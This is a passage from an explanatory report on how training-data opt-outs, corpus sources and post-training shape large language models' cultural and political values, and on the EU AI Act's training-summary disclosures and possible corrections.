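Each sum runs over the possible answers and measures how far one distribution is from the midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Similarity is 1 minus the distance. If the democracy question had only these two answers, the model's similarity would be 0.55 to the United States, 0.49 to Turkey and 0.22 to Russia. A country's overall score is its average similarity to the model across the questions.

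In this example, the model is closest to the United States but not very close to any of the three countries. Americans were divided, while the model strongly favoured one answer. A similarity ranking therefore shows which population a model resembles most, even if it resembles none of them well.

Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and North Americans supplied most of the human feedback for its post-training, so either could explain the result. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) report in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that Atari and colleagues similarly found in 2023, using psychological measures, that models most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

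*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of the world's cultures. The map combines answers to ten questions, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride, into two scores. One ranges from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. All five models were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map.

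### Tests on newer models

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated this test with twelve models, most of them American or Chinese, and 88 countries. Ten of the models answered enough questions to be placed on the map. All ten, including the four from Chinese developers, were in the map's self-expression half. GPT-4o's position was close to the average of the GPT models in the original study.

The other two models refused too many questions. Llama 3.1 did not answer those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT did not answer one about national pride. AceGPT was the only tested model built for Arabic speakers, so the results can't show whether training for Arabic moves a model towards Arab countries' values.

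*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four larger models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 countries, interviewed in seven languages. The models answered each question in English and in the respondents' language, with no country mentioned. In a separate test, they predicted how someone from the country would answer. The table shows the average distance from people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change in that distance, where a minus sign means the model came closer.

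| Model | Distance when asked in English | Change when asked in the respondents' language | Change when asked to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | +0.005 | −0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | +0.010 | −0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | −0.012 | −0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.31 | +0.034 | −0.034 |

All four models matched opinion in a country more closely when they had to predict it than when they gave their own answers, and Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries where they improved most. The models therefore contain more information about opinion in these countries than their own answers reflect. A shortage of text about Jordan can't fully explain why a model's default answers differ from Jordanians' answers.

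### Wording, language and national averages

The most damaging objection to these tests is that a model's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Nguyen and Ahmad worded the instructions in 30 ways, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and also repeated the same prompt to measure random variation. Changing only the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. For each model and question, they compared this noise with the differences between models, and the noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

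That result undermines rankings of one model against another more than it undermines the finding that the models lean Western. The comparison shows only whether the survey can be used to distinguish models from each other, such as GPT-4o from Mistral, and doesn't show whether it can distinguish either model from Egyptians. Random noise would also be unlikely to put all ten models in the same half of the map, although something common to all the prompts could, such as the instruction to answer as a human being.

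The language of a question also affects a model's answers, but doesn't reliably bring them closer to the views of the people who speak it. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to Americans' answers than to Russians'. In the 2026 test, asking in the respondents' language helped only Gemini, and only slightly. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared models' political neutrality in 16 languages on 14 topics. Even for the two languages whose answers differed most on one topic, the difference shrank or reversed on others, so the answers in neither language had a fixed political lean.

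*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis that reviews this research, describes some contrary evidence from a 2024 study that simulated survey respondents in Arabic and English. The study's models matched a culture better when researchers used the culture's dominant language and the models' pretraining suited it. However, the researchers also told the models whom to imitate, so the language may have helped them reproduce those people's views without changing the opinions in the models' default answers.

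National averages hide disagreement within a country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. For example, when asked one of their questions, whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of Russians said it was unacceptable and 42% said it was acceptable. When the model had to answer as a Russian would, it gave a stereotyped answer that didn't reflect this division, with a probability of 73.9% for "unacceptable" and 0.5% for "acceptable".

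The distances in the table partly measure how divided people are, because each model gave a single answer per question and condition. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from it, even though half the population agrees with the model. A distance of 0 therefore isn't a realistic target for a model that has to choose one answer.

### From the corpus to the answers

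Even a reliable measurement of a model's Western lean wouldn't show that Western text caused it. One way to investigate the cause is to check whether the model's opinions also appear in its training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the English text used to train three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Every dataset had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, with ratios from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. The models also responded to 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the stances in the data and in the models' responses had an average correlation of 0.88.

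This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four pretraining datasets were so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that Olmo's answers would probably match Falcon's corpus almost as well as its own. The study can't show that a corpus with different politics would have produced a different model, and Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't establish cause. The similarity of the datasets suggests that ordinary differences in filtering leave the broad direction of political content unchanged. Opt-outs that remove a few per cent of the text may also leave it unchanged.

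A better test changes the text and keeps everything else the same. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *State media control influences large language models*. They took copies of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that was trained on little Chinese text, and continued pretraining each on one of three kinds of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the state, unscripted articles from state-controlled media, or general web text. The two sets of news articles covered similar topics and dates. All copies then had the same kind of post-training, in English.

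Training on web text, unscripted news or scripted news made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a mixed system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

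The experiment shows that the source of text can change a model's opinions even when the language, topics and dates are similar. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in ordinary pretraining, because Llama 2 was trained on the articles in a concentrated batch near the end, whereas a commercial model's training data mixes such articles with trillions of other tokens. The 80% is how often an answer became more favourable, and many of those changes may have been small.

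Waight and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, and asked the models about each country's politics in that language and in English. Where the press is less free, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. Where the press is freest, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly more critical. The original audit used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models, and the pattern held when the team repeated it with the newest models available at publication. This part of the evidence is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many other ways that could explain it.

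The findings suggest how opt-outs could influence opinions. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than others, while state-owned outlets often have no paywall. State media supply 5.3% of the Arabic pages in FineWeb2. If the other publishers withheld a tenth of their text and state media withheld none, the state's share would rise to about 5.9%. Excluding state outlets by web address would not remove all of their text. In an open multilingual corpus, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with state-coordinated news, but only 12% were on known government or news sites.

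*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) also kept the language the same, comparing language models trained on Chinese Wikipedia with ones trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia from the Chinese company Baidu. The models differed on political subjects in ways that reflected censorship. They were far simpler than today's models, but the result makes it harder to attribute differences between Chinese and English answers to language alone.

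### What image datasets can add

Researchers can count demographic groups more directly in images than in text, because people are often visible in images, while text corpora rarely record who wrote each document. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a dataset of 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl.

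For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", researchers calculated how often pictures with that word in the caption showed women rather than men. They then examined the gender associations of these words in CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. The dataset counts predicted roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender associations across words.

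The 60–70% is the share of variation in the models' associations that a straight line predicts from the dataset, not the share of the bias that the models copied. If a model doubled every difference in the dataset, a straight line would still predict its associations perfectly. The rest of the variation could come from less direct associations in the data or from the training method. The researchers didn't retrain a model on a dataset with different proportions, so the finding is a correlation, though a more detailed one than the comparison of eight policy issues.

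The audit provides little evidence about countries. Its closest measure to national origin was race and ethnicity, and those results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white. Opinions are also harder to trace than gender. A picture of a woman with "nurse" in its caption links the word to gender directly, but what a model writes about immigration may draw on thousands of texts that never state an opinion. These image models also weren't post-trained as assistants, and that training could strengthen or suppress what a text model learned earlier.

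### Pretraining or post-training?

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often follows, teaching the model to favour the better of two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' opinions changed during both stages, using 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion.

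Researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two popular datasets, neither of which was meant to teach political opinions. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from one Llama 3 model by 38 percentage points. Alpaca hardly changed that probability, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Most of the immigration examples in WildChat were neutral and most of those in Alpaca were supportive, so each model had moved towards the stance of its training examples.

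Preference training with standard datasets usually changed models' opinions less, though two of the three methods raised support on climate change by 20 points or more. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets tend to differ in style rather than opinion. When the researchers built pairs with opposite opinions, one common method produced large shifts.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the mix of opinions directly. The researchers selected American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then built eleven fine-tuning datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Among a Llama model's answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mix. On questions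 that the data covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. On other questions, their answers shifted in the same direction, but by less.

Fine-tuning can therefore override the opinions a model learned in pretraining, at least when the examples state opinions directly. But several findings suggest that pretraining still matters:

- Ceron and colleagues found that the pretrained version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its later versions on the eight issues.
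- *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that pretrained models already had some knowledge of how opinions are distributed among people, although post-training generally made them better at estimating it.
- The effect of Chinese news on Llama 2 survived English post-training.
- In 2023, Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model most resembled.

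These results are compatible if pretraining supplies a range of opinions and post-training influences which ones a model expresses, or whether it takes a side. Training on WildChat, for example, mostly made models neutral rather than giving them opposite opinions. It is harder to say which stage matters more, because the fine-tuning experiments didn't also vary the pretraining text.

Comparing finished models from different countries doesn't separate the effects of training text from those of later alignment. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region influences its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules at the same time. *Faithful or evasive?* cites research in which Chinese and American models grouped more by alignment method than by developer nationality.

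Opinions can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, and Liu and colleagues found that the small model acquired the larger one's political preferences even when the output contained no explicit opinion questions. So even if a developer obeys every opt-out, its model could pick up opinions from withheld text if it is trained on the output of a model that learned from that text.

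### What models know about different countries

The effect of training text on factual knowledge is easier to explain than its effect on values, because a model can't learn the date of a local election that no document in its corpus mentions. But a higher error rate on questions about a country doesn't by itself show that the corpus lacked the facts. The model may perform poorly in the language of the question, or the test may have marked a correct answer wrong.

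*The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4, on local cultural knowledge in English and in local languages. The models were consistently more proficient in English, but almost everywhere they had better access to local knowledge in the local language. Raw scores can hide this. Suppose a model answers 80% of general questions correctly in English and 70% in Greek, but 60% of questions about Greek customs in both languages. The equal scores on Greek customs hide an advantage for Greek, because the model matched its English score despite its weaker command of Greek.

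This suggests that models learn many local facts from local-language text and don't fully transfer them to English. If so, removing Greek pages could leave a model without knowledge of Greece that English pages wouldn't replace. The finding doesn't show how much text would have to be removed before this happened. Experiments on the data compliance gap, described earlier, found little general loss from obeying opt-outs, but they used only English text.

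Waight and colleagues examined what models say about vaccination schedules, which differ between countries, and concluded that public health institutions can also influence models through what they publish. The effect depended partly on whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. In that case, the health ministry's publications compete with less foreign advice, so their absence from a training corpus would probably matter more.

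*Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented attitudes to health more accurately for internet users, people with more education, people with higher incomes, and countries where more people are online. These groups probably write more of the web, but their survey answers may also be easier to predict.

Tests can exaggerate the errors that users outside the United States would encounter. Nayeem and Rafiei looked at spelling, dates, times and units in 11 well-known text benchmarks and found that American conventions made up between 62% and 94% of the cases they could classify. When they rewrote correct answers in another valid form, such as a different date format, the share that received full marks on one reading test fell from 100% to 33%. A model that writes dates the British way could therefore appear less knowledgeable than one that writes them the American way.

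### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have removed text from a pretraining corpus by country, or because its owners had opted out, and then measured the model's values. The state media experiment added text, and the fine-tuning experiments changed a later stage of training.

A calculation suggests how small an effect such a study might have to detect. Suppose European text makes up 20% of a corpus and 70% of it favours some policy, compared with 50% of the other text, so that 54% of the whole corpus favours the policy. If Europeans withhold 8% of their text and nobody else withholds any, the figure falls to 53.74%. If the developer leaves out all European text, it falls to 50%. A model whose answers matched the corpus exactly would change by 0.26 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second. Even if training made the first change five times larger, it would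 be about 1.3 points, far less than the 38-point effect of fine-tuning on WildChat.

These numbers are invented, and a model's opinions may not change in proportion to its training text. But they give researchers a reason to start with an extreme case, such as removing all text from one country. If this doesn't change the model's answers, small opt-outs are unlikely to change them either. If it does, researchers can remove smaller amounts to find where the effect disappears.

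The experiment would need at least these versions of the corpus, topped up to the same number of tokens:

1. The full corpus.
2. The corpus without sites that have opted out.
3. The corpus without randomly chosen sites, matched with the opted-out sites in language, topic and amount of text.
4. The corpus without any text from one country.
5. The corpus without the same amount of text chosen at random from other countries, matched in language and topic as far as possible.

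The researchers would train several models on each version, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. The effect of opt-outs would be the difference between models trained on the second and third versions, and the effect of losing a country would be the difference between the fourth and fifth. Either effect would count only if it was clearly larger than the differences between models trained on the same version.

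All the models would then go through the same post-training. Testing them before and after would show whether post-training strengthened or removed the effect. The tests should include survey questions in several wordings and languages, and the answers should be compared with the full range of opinion in each country, including how much people disagree. The tests should also include factual questions about the country whose text was missing, since a model's factual answers could become less accurate even if its survey answers stayed the same.

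A small experiment to test the effect of a text's origin looks feasible. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) used 26 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Each had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. In each language, some models were trained on web pages originally written in that language and others on text machine-translated from English. The paper used the models to find reliable benchmarks, but they could also help separate the effect of a text's language from that of its origin. If a Finnish model trained on translated English text gave more American answers than one trained on original Finnish pages, language couldn't explain the difference, because both were trained on Finnish text.

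Researchers could also test for differences in values using the pairs of models that Fan and colleagues trained to measure the data compliance gap, because the models in each pair already differ in whether their training text includes sites that opted out. However, small pretrained models follow instructions poorly and often answer survey questions inconsistently. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities that each model gives to opposing statements, or fine-tune all the models on the same neutral examples first. If they still found no difference, larger models might show one.

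## Whether developers measure the skew, and how it can be corrected

For most commercial models, only the developer could calculate how much text from each country was left out because of refusals. EU law now requires developers to publish a description of their training data, but the required description includes far less information than that calculation would need.

### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the AI Act, which also contains the duty to respect opt-outs, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary requirement applies to models released in the EU since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, from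 pretraining to post-training.

A reader learns little from this form about whose writing a model was trained on. The provider reports the amount of text as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. One model in the middle range could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. The provider describes the languages in words, and mentions regional or demographic characteristics only if it has the information readily available and considers it relevant and practicable to report. It should also describe, in words, the geography of the pages its own crawlers collected. The Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets.

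Providers use the form to explain how they respect opt-outs, but it has no field for how much text those opt-outs remove. All the sizes on the form are for the data after processing, so readers cannot compare them with the sizes before processing.

The required list of the top 10% of crawled domains could help researchers measure the skew, because they could look up where those sites are based. However, the list covers only sites that the provider crawled itself or had others crawl for it. A provider that uses Common Crawl's archive has to name the archive and describe how it selected pages, but doesn't have to list the websites.

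The European Commission expects the summaries to help companies that build products on a model assess how diverse its training data is, and so to help protect linguistic and cultural diversity. A size range and a sentence about languages are a poor basis for such an assessment.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI released GPT-5 a few days after the duty took effect, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Both published only very brief descriptions of the training data at the time, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

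Two of the three belong to the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group that has continued the search. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* now counts 80 summaries and lists 46 other models that appear to need one. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026 and is investigating compliance.

All five companies have now published summaries for some of their models. They include OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, and Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers a small model, Ministral 3 8B. The table compares what the companies disclose about languages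 and places. The last column gives the AI Accountability Lab's grades for transparency and usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F.

| Model | Languages | Places | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | "Strong English coverage", with substantial text in EU and other languages | Aims for broad geographic coverage | C+, D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Many languages, "representative of the internet in general" | None given | C+, C |
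| Claude Opus 5 | Seven named examples, from English to Breton | Websites from "a range of different countries" | C, D+ |
| Muse Spark | "Multiple languages", including the EU's | Multiple "geographies" | C, D+ |
| Ministral 3 8B | Broad representation of official EU languages | None given | C, C |

None of the five companies gives a percentage for any language or country, or says how much text it left out because of refusals. Google's phrase could describe very different corpora, since estimates of English's share of the web range from 20% of pages to about half of websites. Anthropic puts Korean, which has tens of millions of speakers, in the same group of lower-volume languages as Breton.

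OpenAI says it takes text from Common Crawl and tries to apply sites' robots.txt rules against GPTBot to such datasets, where it can obtain those rules. A site that blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler may therefore still keep its pages out of OpenAI's corpus. OpenAI doesn't state whether it applies today's rules to pages collected years ago.

Meta could disclose more than any other developer about which countries its training data comes from, because it trains on Facebook and Instagram posts and usually knows each account's country. It names both services as sources but doesn't break the data down by country or give the number of objections. For the websites it crawls, it refers readers to a page about its crawlers. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had named the websites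 it crawled.

The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model a D+ on both counts. In the model card, DeepSeek divides V4's pretraining data into two broad categories, one being publicly available information from the internet.

The best-known comparison of companies' openness, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, is older than most of these documents. Its latest edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. DeepSeek got 0 for explaining how it acquires data, according to CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the French company's policy at the time: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral has since had to drop that policy, though its summary is vague.

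### Open projects

Open projects received the best scores. Apertus's document scored highest of the five that Blankvoort and colleagues assessed, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, used an optional field to explain that its data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. Large companies could use the same field to describe their own sources.

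The grades measure how well a provider completes the form, so even a perfect summary may omit the refusal rate. Open projects also let outsiders examine the text itself, so researchers could measure which dialects C4's word list removed and could retrain models without the sites that had opted out. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's or Google's training data.

### The minimum a developer would have to report

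To show the effect of refusals, a developer would have to count tokens by language and estimated country, before and after applying each filter and each kind of refusal. The table gives an invented example for German-language text, in billions of tokens.

| Stage | Germany | Austria | Country unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the crawl | 400 | 40 | 160 |
| After removing copies and low-quality pages | 200 | 22 | 78 |
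| After applying robots.txt and other opt-outs | 184 | 21 | 75 |
| After personal objections and erasure requests | 183.9 | 21 | 75 |
| Shown to the model, counting repeats | 368 | 63 | 150 |

Opt-outs remove 8% of Germany's remaining text and about 5% of Austria's, which lowers Germany's share from 66.7% to 65.7%. Personal objections make no visible difference. The developer then shows the model Austrian text three times and the rest twice, which lowers Germany's share to 63.3%. A reader could see from these figures that the developer's weighting changed the mix more than the opt-outs and objections did.

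The order of the rows matters because, if the developer applied opt-outs before the quality filter, the loss counted for opt-outs would include spam that the filter would have discarded anyway. The hardest text to count is the text the crawler never fetched because robots.txt disallowed it. The developer would have to estimate it, for instance from how much text the same sites supplied before they blocked the crawler.

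Most of this would take little work, since the Olmo and Apertus teams have already published many such counts. The new work would be estimating which country each text comes from, and the developer should publish the method's error rate beside the results.

Companies can object that such a table would reveal their recipe to competitors. This concern is reasonable for the last row, which shows how a developer blends its data, but much weaker for the refusal rows. Knowing that 8% of a company's German text came from sites that opted out would not help a rival build a better model.

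### Giving scarce text more weight

A developer that finds a shortage can repeat the available text during training. Suppose a training run covers 1,000 billion tokens, and a small language has only 2 billion tokens of distinct text, or 0.2% of the total. To raise the language's share to 2%, the developer has to include 20 billion tokens of it, so each document appears ten times.

Developers already make large changes like this, as the Apertus team did with English and the Olmo team did with educational code. The extra repeats take no more computing power if the training run stays the same length, but in this example they displace 18 billion tokens in other languages.

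Repeating text adds no new information, though. The model learns less from the tenth pass over a document than from the first, and with enough repetition it begins to memorise passages, which is also a privacy risk. If a local blog names a neighbour and describes his illness, a model trained on the post ten times is more likely to reproduce it than one trained on it once. Speakers of small languages would bear more of this risk than speakers of English, whose text the developer doesn't need to repeat.

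Weighting can also hide the effect of refusals. If opt-outs remove 8% of the small language's text, 1.84 billion tokens remain. The developer can still reach 20 billion by showing them to the model 10.9 times instead of ten. The language still makes up 2% of training, although 160 million tokens of people's writing are no longer included. A useful report therefore has to give the amount of distinct text as well as the amount shown to the model.

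### When the missing writers were different

Giving a country's text extra weight also multiplies any imbalance among the authors whose text remains. In the earlier example, half of a country's text favours some view, and authors on that side withhold 20% of their text while the others withhold 5%. The table starts with 100 tokens and shows three ways to correct the loss.

| | Favours the view | Does not | Share in favour |
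|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusals | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After refusals | 40 | 47.5 | 45.7% |
| Country restored to 100 tokens | 45.7 | 54.3 | 45.7% |
| Country raised to 200 tokens | 91.4 | 108.6 | 45.7% |
| Each side restored separately | 50 | 50 | 50% |

When the developer restores the country to 100 tokens, the side that refused less gets 54.3 of them, more than its authors wrote. At 200 tokens, the gap between the sides is 17.1 tokens, up from 7.5 just after the refusals.

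Restoring each side separately appears to solve this. The developer would have to classify every document by its view, then count the first side's text 1.25 times and the other's 1.05 times. Polling companies similarly give more weight to the young people who answered a survey when too few did. The method works only if the people who answered resemble the ones who didn't.

Suppose the 10 tokens withheld on the first side were everything its trade unionists had written. Weighting brings the view back to 50 tokens, but none of them contains a trade unionist's reasons for holding it. No weight can restore those reasons, because any multiple of zero is zero. Checking only the balance of views would not reveal this loss.

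### Paying for text

Developers can add missing writing to their training data only if someone supplies it. They already license news archives, mostly from large publications in languages with plenty of text, but so far this has done little for languages with little text. Outsiders can't track the effect of licensing because companies only have to state on the EU form whether they have licensed data and of what type, such as text or images. The form offers "yes" or "no", but OpenAI and Mistral AI both added a third box, "other", and wrote that they had partnerships or access agreements.

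A licence also has to come from someone who controls a large amount of text. A publisher can sell its archive in one contract, but a developer that wants the everyday writing of ten thousand people in a region has to find each of them or buy their writing from the platform they use. If it buys from the platform, the platform, not the writers, decides whether to sell and gets the money.

Companies can also pay people to write, which is a realistic way to improve how a model answers but an expensive way to build a pretraining corpus. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to produce examples of office work, and could pay speakers of a dialect in the same way. At an assumed €0.05 a word, ten thousand examples of 300 words each, which may be enough for post-training, would cost €150,000. A billion tokens of pretraining text would cost about €33 million, assuming 1.5 tokens to a word.

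Paid writers are also a selected group, because they have free time and are willing to work for an AI company. They may differ from the people who refused as much as the remaining bloggers do. And a complaint about a landlord written for a fee will probably not read like a real one.

### Openly licensed collections

Some text needs no negotiation because its licence already allows anyone to reuse it. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest such collection in German, *The German Commons*, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. They accepted only documents with explicit licences that permit redistribution, changes and commercial use, which excludes most web crawls. Their stricter rules on licences and quality cut the German part of an earlier collection, Common Corpus, from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. They then added newer versions of datasets and further sources.

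The collection contains a substantial amount of German text, equal to about 4% of all the non-English web text in the first stage of Apertus's training. But most of it is old. Three newspaper archives supply 47% of the tokens. The largest contains German newspapers from 1671 to 1994, and another ends in the early 20th century. Public-domain books, most of them presumably old too, supply a further 32%.

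Writing by living members of the public is much scarcer. Discussions among Wikipedia's editors make up 0.8% of the tokens, and readers' comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* 0.06%. YouTube subtitles, at 9%, are the largest source of recent language, although some are machine translations. If a thousand German bloggers opted out and a developer replaced their posts with text from this collection, German would keep its share of the corpus, but a newspaper report from 1890 might replace a nurse's post from 2025. The model could still learn grammar and history from the replacement text, but it might also pick up opinions from the German Empire.

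The work costs little compared with licensing, since libraries and public institutions have already digitised the text. However, the researchers relied on the providers' licence information without checking it independently. They reduced the risk of errors by taking text mainly from established institutions, such as national libraries and courts.

Countries with less well-funded archives cannot easily copy the approach, and even German has much less openly licensed text than English. Gienapp and colleagues describe the Common Pile, an English-only collection of about 2 trillion tokens, which is 13 times the size of the German Commons. In Common Crawl, English has only about seven times as many pages as German. The comparison is rough because the projects count tokens differently and have different rules, but it suggests that training only on openly licensed text would increase the dominance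 of English.

### Synthetic and translated text

A developer can also have a model write the missing text, or translate it from English. OpenAI generates synthetic data partly for languages and subjects in which specialised training data is scarce. In the earlier example, the developer could add 18 billion translated tokens to the small language's 2 billion, which would bring the language to 2% of training without repeating any text.

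Nine-tenths of its text would then describe the places and concerns of people who write in English. A Greek translation of an American article about health insurance teaches a model Greek words but nothing about Greek hospitals. In the tests described earlier, models generally had better access to local knowledge in the local language, so translation seems least useful for the facts that an opt-out by local publishers would remove.

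Text that a model writes from scratch has a different problem, because it can pass that model's opinions on to a model trained on it, as Liu and colleagues found. A developer that uses an English-dominated model to fill a gap in Tagalog training text may therefore get fluent Tagalog that expresses the same opinions the model expresses in English.

Asking the model to imitate the missing people may not help either, because it may produce a stereotype of them, as the model that Durmus and colleagues tested did with Russians. A million posts generated this way would add Russian text to the corpus but make Russians appear to disagree less with one another. These methods are cheap and can teach vocabulary, grammar or the format of a task, but there is little reason to trust them as a source of a population's views.

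### Ratings from many countries

A model's values may be easier to correct in post-training. A developer can ask people in many countries to compare the model's answers, then train it to produce answers like the ones they choose. The raters can agree to take part and be paid, so the developer doesn't have to train on anyone's blog against their wishes.

The post-training experiments described earlier suggest that this can work if the answers people compare express different opinions. Recruiting raters in fifty countries would have little effect on the model's values if they only chose between two versions of the same opinion.

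Combining the ratings is harder than collecting them. Suppose a developer recruits 100 people in each of ten countries. In one country, 80 of them prefer answer A, and in each of the others only 30 do. Only 350 of the 1,000 raters prefer A, so a model trained on the pooled ratings will learn to give B to everyone, including people in the first country, even though that country had as many raters as each of the others.

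The developer could instead train the model to give a different answer in each country. But that requires the user's location, or a guess at it, and the 20 people who preferred B in the first country would be outvoted there. A third option is to train the model to describe the disagreement. This works for a question about immigration policy, but not when the model has to act, such as when a user asks for help writing a joke about religion.

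Ratings have the same selection problem as commissioned text, because raters need internet access, time and some willingness to help an AI company. Raters can also only choose among answers the model can produce. If every document about a local election is missing from the corpus, raters can mark a wrong date as wrong, but collecting enough corrections to replace a local newspaper's coverage would amount to rewriting that coverage.

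### Is absence something to correct?

Every correction so far treats missing text as a defect, but one can also see it as the result of people using their rights. On this view, a woman who withholds her blog from training doesn't owe anyone a more accurate model of how Bavarians talk. If she stopped blogging, the training data would lack the same text, and no one would suggest that she had to continue.

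The main objection to honoring her refusal is that it also affects people who write like her and did not refuse. But an interest in someone else's writing does not give anyone a right to it. The effect on the others is a reason for the developer to ask more people or pay them, rather than ignore her refusal.

European law doesn't give authors an absolute right to refuse. The copyright exception for scientific research, for example, applies even to authors who opt out. In its notice on training summaries, the European Commission lists the protection of intellectual property alongside respect for linguistic and cultural diversity, but doesn't say what developers should do when the two conflict.

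The argument that absence is a choice also applies fully only to people who made the choice themselves, such as someone who found Meta's form and filled it in. It hardly applies to the Czech shops whose platform added an opt-out to their robots.txt files in 2026, or to the Europeans who would have shared their posts during Meta's pause. A company made the decision in those cases, and a correction could begin by asking the people concerned. Many may refuse, since few of the German users in noyb's survey wanted Meta to train on their data.

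Some corrections are easier than others to reconcile with people's refusal to have their writing used. Weighting, licensing and commissioning use no text from those who refused. Old newspapers raise few conflicts because most of their authors are dead. Synthetic text is more doubtful. If the speakers of a small language decide together that they do not want AI companies to use it, a developer could still have an older model, trained before that decision, produce a billion tokens in the language. The developer would be complying with every opt-out while doing what the speakers wanted to prevent.

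### Measuring origin without tracking people

A developer has to know whose text is missing before it can correct the skew, and finding out may involve personal data. To estimate a blogger's country, software may use her description of herself or the location of her account. To restore the balance between two political views, the developer would have to label documents by opinion. If it can identify the writers, those labels are data about their political opinions, one of the GDPR's special categories, and could be more sensitive than the blogs themselves.

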